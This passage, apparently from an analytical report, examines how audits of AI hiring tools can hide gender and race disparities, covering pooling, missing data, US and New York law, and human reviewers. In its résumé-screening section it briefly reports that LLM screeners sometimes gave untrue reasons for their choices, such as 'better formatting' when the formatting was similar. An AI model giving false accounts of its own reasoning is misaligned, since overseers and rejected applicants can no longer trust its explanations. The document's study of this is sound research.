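| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

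Selection rates at both jobs break the four-fifths rule, and chance would rarely produce such a large difference at either (p = 0.005), yet the pooled rates for men and women are equal. Pooling can hide gaps in average scores in the same way. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, women average half a standard deviation below men at job A and half a standard deviation above them at job B, so the pooled gap is zero. The advantage some women have at job B does not help the women who lose out at job A.

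Pooling can even hide a disadvantage that a group faces in every job. Suppose an easy job passes 80% of men and 60% of women, and a hard one passes 20% of men and 15% of women. The impact ratio for women is 0.75 in both. If 120 of 200 women and 110 of 300 men apply for the easy job, and the rest apply for the hard one, then 84 women and 126 men pass, which is 42% of each group. Women pass at a lower rate in each job but at the same rate overall, because a larger share of them applied for the easy job. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can also create a pooled gap when no single job has one.

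### Four million applications, one job at a time

Bommasani and colleagues used records from the vendor pymetrics to test how much pooling hides in practice. The company's models score how applicants play online games, not what they write or say, so the results don't show how text-based scorers behave. The results are still relevant to auditing those scorers, because the audit method is the same whatever the scores are based on.

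Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics's database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, who made up 58% of applicants at the average position. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could not veto the findings.

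The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.32% | 14.74% |
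| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.46% | 0.82% |
| Women | 55.1% | 1.75% | 0.56% |
| Men | 55.7% | 0.10% | 0.02% |

Every racial group passes the four-fifths rule when the positions are pooled. The lowest ratio of selection rates, for Black applicants, is 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90. But 82 of the 772 positions with enough data had adverse impact against Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended as often as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed.

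Pooling jobs by occupation hid almost as much. Among management jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 5 of 34 positions had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose combined figures showed adverse impact.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compares the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. This describes job A and job B well but fits the pymetrics data only partly, because the pooled selection rates for Black and white applicants differ by 5.8 percentage points. With this many applications, that difference is about 40 standard errors from zero. An auditor looking only for ratios below 0.8 would have missed this warning in the pooled data.

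The results for gender were much milder, with adverse impact against women at 17 positions and against men at one. As with race, these figures can't show whether the models were biased, because the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

Selection rates also don't show whether the same people keep failing. The company stores applicants' game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so someone who applies to several of its clients is often scored on the same performance. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If decisions had been independent, with a 42% failure rate, the figure would have been about 3%.

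### Gender combined with race

The mild result for women as a whole conceals large differences between them.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.48% | 43.84% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 6.70% | 19.61% |
| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 1.21% | 2.72% |
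| White women | 58.2% | 0.36% | 0.67% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.67% | 35.43% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 5.23% | 19.47% |

An audit by gender alone would show that fewer than 1% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women. But when Black women are compared with the most-selected combination of race and gender, 44% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. Black women submitted only about 8% of women's applications, so their results barely affect the average for women.

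Black men's results were similar, and their pooled selection rate was slightly lower than Black women's. The data therefore don't suggest that Black women faced a penalty for gender on top of one for race. But a vendor that reported only how women compared with men would have told a Black woman very little about her own chances.

Dividing applicants into more groups also makes each group more likely to fail the test by chance. An impact ratio compares each group with whichever group did best, and luck tends to raise the best of eight results more than the better of two. If two groups of equal size have the same true selection rate, there is a 2.5% chance that a given group will fall at least 1.96 standard errors below the other. With eight such groups, the chance that it will fall that far below the highest is about 11%. Some positions in the second table may have been flagged for this reason,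 although requiring a ratio below 0.8 and correcting for multiple tests both reduce the number.

New York's published audits also suggest that gaps appear in comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of these audits, and 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of those low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

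### Barcelona's employment agency

Gender gaps can vary more between jobs than they did at pymetrics. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff search a commercial database, TalentClue, and shortlist candidates for employers. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022.

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting was less even for some kinds of job. Women's selection rate was 1.03 times men's for part-time jobs but 0.76 times for full-time jobs. It was 1.01 times men's for jobs paying under €15,000 and 0.79 times for those paying €15,000 to €24,000.

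Pooling does not fully explain the contrast, because the overall figure concerns hiring and the others concern shortlisting. Staff also chose whom to shortlist, so the results describe the whole process and can't be attributed to the software. Still, an auditor looking only at the overall hiring figures would have had no reason to examine full-time jobs.

Pooling years can mislead in the same way. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a single figure for the whole period would understate the gap at the start and overstate it at the end.

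### What an average of impact ratios can conceal

Some vendors calculate an impact ratio for each model but emphasise the average. AssessFirst, a French company, scores applicants on a personality questionnaire. Its researchers, working with academics, scored the same 273,293 people with each of 208 models built for 18 employers. Women passed less often than men under 124 models, with an average impact ratio of 0.91, and men passed less often than women under the other 84, with an average of 0.90. The researchers concluded that the algorithm does not show gender inequalities.

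The ratios for individual models went as low as 0.74 for women and 0.71 for men, and 11 models fell below 0.8. The sample is too large for chance to explain these results. The researchers report the 11 models, but applicants for one of those jobs are scored by that job's model, so the average across models doesn't show how it treats their group.

Their average scores show gaps cancelling out even more clearly. Across all the models, women averaged 52.97 and men 53.22 on a 0 to 100 scale, a d of about −0.02. Within each model, the absolute value of d averaged 0.11.

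An earlier analysis by pymetrics covered 60 models that 26 employers had used on about 400,000 candidates. The average ratio was 0.98 for women relative to men and 0.93 for Black relative to white candidates. The company presented these results as evidence that machine learning can reduce disparate impact. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the newer findings.

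The earlier analysis contained a clue to those findings. The ratios for Black candidates had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve centered on 0.93, about one model in ten would be below 0.8. That is close to the 10.62% of positions that Bommasani and colleagues later identified with a somewhat different test. For women, the standard deviation was only 0.05, so almost no models would be below 0.8.

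An average can conceal a bad result even when every ratio is calculated correctly. Nine jobs with a ratio of 0.95 and one with 0.45 average 0.90. When ratios can exceed 1, the average can also appear to favor whichever group's rate is in the numerator. In the opening example, women's selection rate divided by men's is 0.67 for job A and 1.50 for job B. The average is 1.08, so women appear to have an advantage. Dividing men's rate by women's gives the same two numbers in the opposite order, so men appear to have an advantage as well. AssessFirst avoided this problem by averaging the two sets of models separately. A vendor could avoid it more simply by publishing the lowest ratio and the number of ratios below 0.8.

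### The cost of splitting the data

Testing each job separately makes the groups much smaller. At a position with 15 Black and 15 white applicants, about half of whom pass, the two selection rates would have to differ by at least 36 percentage points to be statistically significant, so most real gaps there would go undetected. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, which is partly why they think their results understate the total adverse impact.

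Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduced the number of positions that appeared to have adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. The researchers rely mainly on the corrected figures but argue that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much in enforcement, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

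Auditors can combine hundreds of weak job-level tests into one by squaring the z-value from each job and adding up the squares. The combined test checks whether women's and men's selection rates differ at any of the jobs, in either direction, so it can detect gaps that cancel out in a pooled ratio. At jobs A and B, the z-values are −2.83 and 2.83, so the total is 16. If neither job had a true gap, a total that high would occur about 0.03% of the time. The test doesn't identify which jobs have gaps, and it is unreliable when jobs have only a handful of applicants.

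### Missing and guessed gender

All these comparisons leave out people whose gender the auditor doesn't know. That was 52% of applicants in the pymetrics data, and 83% of the New York audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much the missing records could matter. If s of a group's n known applicants passed, and x applicants have no recorded gender, then

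s / (n + x) ≤ group's true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit on a group's selection rate assumes that all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to it and failed, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and passed. Suppose 60 of 200 women and 90 of 300 men pass, and another 100 applicants have no recorded gender. Both recorded rates are 30%, so the reported impact ratio is 1.00. But women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 53%, and at 20% their ratio to the men's recorded rate would be 0.67.

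Across the New York audits that disclosed how many records were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they divided the missing applicants between groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure was 28%. An auditor can often narrow the range further, because the software has scored the missing applicants too and their pass rate is known.

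Under the same formula, women's overall selection rate at pymetrics could be anywhere from about 15% to 88%, though the extremes are implausible. The missing records are a more practical problem because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask applicants for demographic details. If an employer refuses, all its positions drop out of the analysis, and nobody can tell whether they resemble the others.

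When applicants' gender is missing from the data, some auditors guess it, as HireVue did from images. Random errors in these guesses make the groups' pass rates look more alike. Suppose 30% of men and 20% of women pass, the groups are the same size, and software mislabels 10% of each group. The recorded rates will be 29% and 21%, and the impact ratio will rise from 0.67 to 0.72. At the 1% error rate HireVue reported, the effect would be negligible.

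Mistakes related to the scores can exaggerate the gap instead. If software guesses gender from applicants' wording, it will count some women who write in a typically masculine style as men. If the scorer also rewards that style, moving those women into the men's group will make the gap look larger than it is. Bommasani and colleagues avoided both problems by using only what applicants had said about themselves, but this left out more than half of the applicants.

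### Applicants who are neither women nor men

Comparing women with men leaves out non-binary applicants, and software that guesses one of two genders will always mislabel them. In the pymetrics data, 0.07% of applicants, or roughly 2,400 people, chose "other" as their gender. That is too few to test position by position, and the study reports no selection rate for them.

New York allows auditors to omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) argues that this can exclude the groups most vulnerable to bias. The 2% threshold is a poor one because estimates become imprecise when a category contains few people, whatever its share of the data. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could omit a category of nearly 20,000 people.

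The Barcelona audit shows that even a tiny group can provide useful evidence. Only 285 records, about 0.06% of the total, belonged to people listed as non-binary or other. The agency shortlisted ten of them (3.5%), compared with 11.9% for men, an impact ratio of 0.295. At the men's rate, about 34 would have been shortlisted. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 0.16 to 0.53, and the uncertainty is greater if some people account for several of the records. The result is clearly worth investigating, but Galdón-Clavell calls it indicative rather than conclusive because the sample is small and the agency's non-binary users may differ from the broader population.

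### What a pooled audit says about one employer

New York accepts audits based on data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that had posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published audits of HireVue tools with some identical results, which probably came from the same analyses.

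How much a pooled audit reveals depends on how similar the employers are. HireVue's gender gaps were larger at each of the four employers it examined than in its mixed pool. Pymetrics used 555 models over the period, and only 42 of them served more than one employer, so a pooled ratio for pymetrics mostly describes models that any given client doesn't use.

Testing each model before an employer uses it is better, but it can still miss adverse impact. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports that the company said it checked its models against the four-fifths rule before deployment and retrained them where necessary. Many positions still had adverse impact once real people applied. A likely reason is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the people pymetrics had tested the model on.

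A pooled audit can still give an employer a reasonable starting point if the vendor publishes how much results vary between clients. Based on the averages and standard deviations in pymetrics' own analysis, a new client could expect a ratio between about 0.88 and 1.08 for women relative to men, and between about 0.73 and 1.13 for Black relative to white applicants. The range for women is fairly reassuring, but the range for Black applicants includes ratios below 0.8, which would break the four-fifths rule, so the client would need to check its own applicants before relying on the vendor's average.

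## What a passed audit means in law and in the hiring decision

A gender audit usually produces a table of averages or impact ratios. After a good result, the employer may still have to defend its hiring practices in court, and applicants still need a recruiter to pick them. The result helps with both, but less than vendors tend to suggest.

### How US law uses a disparity

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination in employment. Under it, a disparity is only the first step in a disparate-impact claim. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes how such a claim proceeds at trial:

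1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a score with a cut-off, causes a disparate impact by sex, race or another protected trait.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

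In the mock-interview research by Booth and colleagues, leaving out voices and faces barely reduced the model's agreement with human ratings and brought the impact ratio closer to 1. With results like these, an applicant rejected by the full model could argue at the third step that the employer should have used the words-only version.

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the employer.

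An audit showing that women and men pass at similar rates protects an employer at the first step of an adverse impact claim. A rejected woman has no disparity to point to, so the employer never has to show that the score is related to the work. But US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so a pass-rate ratio pooled across a vendor's clients is weak protection.

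A gender audit is also no defense against a claim of another kind of discrimination. In May 2025, a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action over alleged age discrimination in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company whose software handles job applications for many large employers. Comparing women's scores with men's would not help Workday defend against that claim.

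### The federal government's retreat

Federal agencies have largely stopped using the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected, pointing to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

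The June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel would make the second step much easier for employers. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it by collecting evidence that it is related to the job. According to the opinion, these validation rules are unlawful, tests and other selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and employers need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An employer could probably meet that standard for almost any interview score, whether or not it predicts performance.

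The office argues that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race or sex. It would therefore limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. That limit is poorly suited to hiring software. Amazon's abandoned screening tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" because of patterns in past résumés, and nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone at Amazon intended this. A court looking for signs of intent might have excused the tool even though it plainly disadvantaged women.

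For now, the opinion changes federal policy more than the law. It does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring notes, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases. In July 2026 the EEOC announced that it planned to rescind the Guidelines, but National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes this as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

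The EEOC also plans to end the annual reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* points out that both sides in a lawsuit can use such data, and that some state laws may still require employers to collect it. Auditors already struggle to find out applicants' gender, and this will get harder if employers keep fewer records.

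The opinion could also make it riskier to fix a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked a strong basis for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites an appeals court decision that applied the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex.

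On that view, if a developer penalises gender gaps while training a model, as HireVue does, a man who would have scored higher without the penalty might sue over the model. It is uncertain whether courts would extend the argument that far. But an employer can no longer assume that adjusting a model until it passes an audit is legally cautious.

### New York's audits and California's rules

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also tell applicants in advance that they use the tool and publish a summary of the audit results, including impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined.

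Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish a bad audit result but does not require anyone to change or withdraw the tool. This holds even for impact ratios below 0.8, which many of the published audits report. "Audited under Local Law 144" therefore means only that someone calculated the ratios, possibly from other employers' applicants.

Many employers appear not to publish anything. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law or is ignoring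 the law.

The city has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Employers with poor results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them and publish nothing. The published ratios may therefore be better than those for hiring software in general.

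Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant to discrimination claims over automated systems. The quality of the testing, how recent it was, what it found and how the employer responded are also relevant. A careful audit can therefore help an employer's defence, and ignoring a bad result can hurt it. This seems a better incentive than New York's because it gives employers a reason to act on what they find.

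### When evaluators see the scores

Whatever an audit finds, people make the final hiring decision in most companies, and they may follow a score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for one gender. One of Sapia.ai's own articles is titled *Females score higher on chat interviews, yet are hired less*.

For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) ran two linked field experiments while hiring a web developer in the US. They used a commercial tool that interviews applicants by text chat and scores their answers from 0 to 100. Women scored 32 on average and men scored 30. The difference was not statistically significant, so the tool would probably have passed a simple gender audit.

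The first experiment tested whether the prospect of automated scoring changes who applies. Of the 726 people who had expressed interest, 76% were men. The researchers invited all of them to answer the same five questions. They told a randomly chosen group that AI would evaluate the answers and told the rest that a hiring team would.

| Told that the evaluator would be | Women who completed the interview | Men who completed the interview |
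|---|---|---|
| A hiring team | 52% | 60% |
| AI | 69% | 48% |

Both changes were statistically significant, though the estimate for women is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from an increase of about 2 percentage points to one of about 34. Women made up 22% of those who completed the interview in the first group and 29% in the second (p = 0.11). In a separate survey of people working in tech, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain part of the effect. An audit of scores would not detect any of this, because people who drop out never receive a score.

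In the second experiment, 507 people who worked in tech, most of them with hiring experience, each rated two women and two men from the pool on how well they would do the job. The researchers told them the ratings would help decide who moved on to the next stage. They all saw the applicants' answers and a short profile. One group also saw first names, a second saw first names and the AI scores, and a third saw neither.

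Evaluators who saw names but no AI scores rated women 2.90 points lower than men on a scale from 0 to 100, an effect size of 0.15. When the names were hidden, the gap was only 0.18 points. Since the applications were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that knowing an applicant's gender lowered women's ratings. The effect size is below Cohen's benchmark for "small", but men were 7.7 percentage points more likely than women to be rated in the top 10%.

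Among evaluators who saw both names and AI scores, the gap was 1.07 points in men's favour and not significant. Avery and colleagues' conclusion that providing the scores removes the gap is too strong, because their own test of the change in the average gap gives a p-value of 0.22. The evidence is stronger near the top of the distribution, where the candidates who matter most to an employer with one vacancy are found. At the 90th percentile, the gap changed by 6.6 points in women's favour (p = 0.02).

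The benefit seems to come mainly from evaluators who believed that men are generally better at web development. Without AI scores, these evaluators rated women 5.6 points below men with similar qualifications. With the scores, the gap was 0.6 points. They may have relied less on the stereotype when they had a score to consider. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

Only 8% of the evaluators' ratings were within five points of the AI score, and evaluators were more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his. Women scored slightly higher than men on the tool, but the evaluators rated men slightly higher. Even if both gaps are due to chance, which is possible, an auditor who examined only the tool's scores would not have known which group was ahead in the final ratings.

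The researchers also combined the two experiments in a simulation. Among applicants at the 90th percentile of ratings, the share of women was 7.7 percentage points higher with AI in both stages than with AI in neither, a 160% increase from about 5%. They estimate that a tool would produce worse results than no AI only if its bias against women exceeded about 25%, and then only for the most selective jobs. This assumes that evaluators would still trust the scores just as much, which is doubtful if the scores looked obviously skewed.

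### When recruiters search from a list

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, people corrected the software in the opposite direction. Its recruiters fill vacancies by searching a database of over 180,000 CVs and usually contacting 15 to 25 suitable people for each job. Since 2023 the company has also shown them a list of 100 candidates chosen by an AI model, which they can check or skip before searching themselves. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters.

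Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 of these searches over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each group of candidates, they divided the share of women in the database whom the recruiters contacted, or the AI recommended, by the same share for men. They took gender from people's own records or inferred it from first names.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
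|---|---|
| The AI's top picks, if recruiters had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, candidates from the list | 0.791 |
| – of these, candidates from the recruiters' own later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the AI's list picked women from it at a higher relative rate than the AI's own ranking would have, and then found more women in their own searches. An audit of the list alone would have given a ratio well below 0.8, but the ratio among the people recruiters contacted was above 0.8.

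Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and AI together produce fairer results than recruiters alone, but this is less certain. They report an improvement of 0.063 in the text, while the figures in their table differ by only 0.041 (0.854 − 0.813). More importantly, recruiters chose when to check the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job looked, so the jobs where they checked it differ from those where they didn't.

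The AI's own picks had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. So even before recruiters did anything, the AI's picks were about 0.03 more balanced for the jobs where recruiters checked the list. Most of the apparent gain from combining people and AI could therefore come from the kind of job.

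These ratios also don't show that equally qualified women and men had unequal chances. The comparison is with everyone in the database, so a search for an electrician will favour men simply because most electricians in it are men. When the researchers compared candidates within occupations, women still had the lower contact rate in most of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women, but 1.39 for executives and board members.

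Hidden names may partly explain why people widened the gap in the tech experiment but narrowed it in Denmark. American evaluators marked women down only when they could see names, and the Danish recruiters never saw them. The tasks, countries and tools also differed, so this is only a plausible guess. Hiding names doesn't explain why recruiters chose more women than the AI did. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices, since the ratio rose from 0.69 among candidates recruiters saw in their search results to 0.81 among those they contacted.

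Employers can't count on people to correct a biased tool. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from LLMs changed people's hiring decisions, and another in which experienced recruiters put in less effort when the AI was better. They also describe research in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of women and men. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but in others people's preferences were strong enough to bias the choices anyway. An auditor therefore needs to follow applicants through to the interview and the job offer, using the same measures at each stage.

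### Equal treatment by a score that doesn't measure ability

A program that assigns scores at random will pass a gender audit if there are enough applicants, and the flaw may not come to light under US law either. If the scores show no gender disparity, the employer never has to defend them, and the capable women and men whom the program rejects have no claim based on a gender gap.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether LLMs can tell a stronger résumé from a weaker one. Nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants is better, so the researchers created résumés whose relative strength they knew. They took 186 job advertisements and used two LLMs to write a résumé that met every requirement of a job. They then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added one to three preferred qualifications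 to make a stronger one.

Nine LLMs compared the résumés in pairs and could choose one or decline. A valid screener should always choose the better-qualified candidate. It should decline when two résumés have the same qualifications and differ only in wording and in signals of race and gender, such as names or awards from professional associations.

The table gives results for six of the models. Each range covers the résumés written by the two LLMs, and the last column is for software engineering jobs.

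| Model | Chose the stronger résumé, one qualification apart | Chose the stronger résumé, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent in the last column because it almost never picked one of two equal candidates. But when one candidate was stronger by a single qualification, it failed to pick that candidate about half the time. In 94% of its errors it picked neither, so its apparent even-handedness comes partly from a general tendency not to choose. Gemma 3 12B was good at recognising clear differences, but it usually picked a winner even when the candidates were equal.

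Choosing between two equally good applicants isn't always gender bias. The reasons the models gave for these choices were sometimes untrue, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. If such choices disadvantage women and men equally, the selection rates will match, but some applicants will still be rejected for no good reason.

When the researchers made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, most models selected some groups more often than others. White men were selected least often, and women were selected more often than men. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at identifying the stronger candidate but did show a difference between groups, so a model can recognise qualifications well and still favour one gender when the qualifications are equal.

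These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so today's models would probably make fewer mistakes. The test is also easier than real hiring. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the models chose the stronger candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. Close decisions matter most when thousands of people apply for one job, because many of them will differ by one qualification or less.

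The study's definition of a better candidate is also narrow. One résumé counts as stronger than another if it lists everything the other does and at least one more qualification from the advertisement. A model could pass this test perfectly by matching résumés to the advertisement, even if the employer had asked for the wrong qualifications. To find out whether the scores predict good work, the employer would still have to compare them with how people perform once hired.

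The city's rule for Local Law 144 requires only selection or scoring rates and impact ratios, although Castleman and colleagues suggest that the law also requires auditors to measure validity. Because the rule doesn't require evidence of validity, a tool that chose applicants by lottery could meet it with nearly perfect results. An employer buying a scorer should ask the vendor for evidence of both validity and fairness for the job it wants to fill. Checking that the model gives higher scores to candidates with more relevant qualifications takes little effort, since the employer can generate test résumés from its own advertisement before any real person applies.
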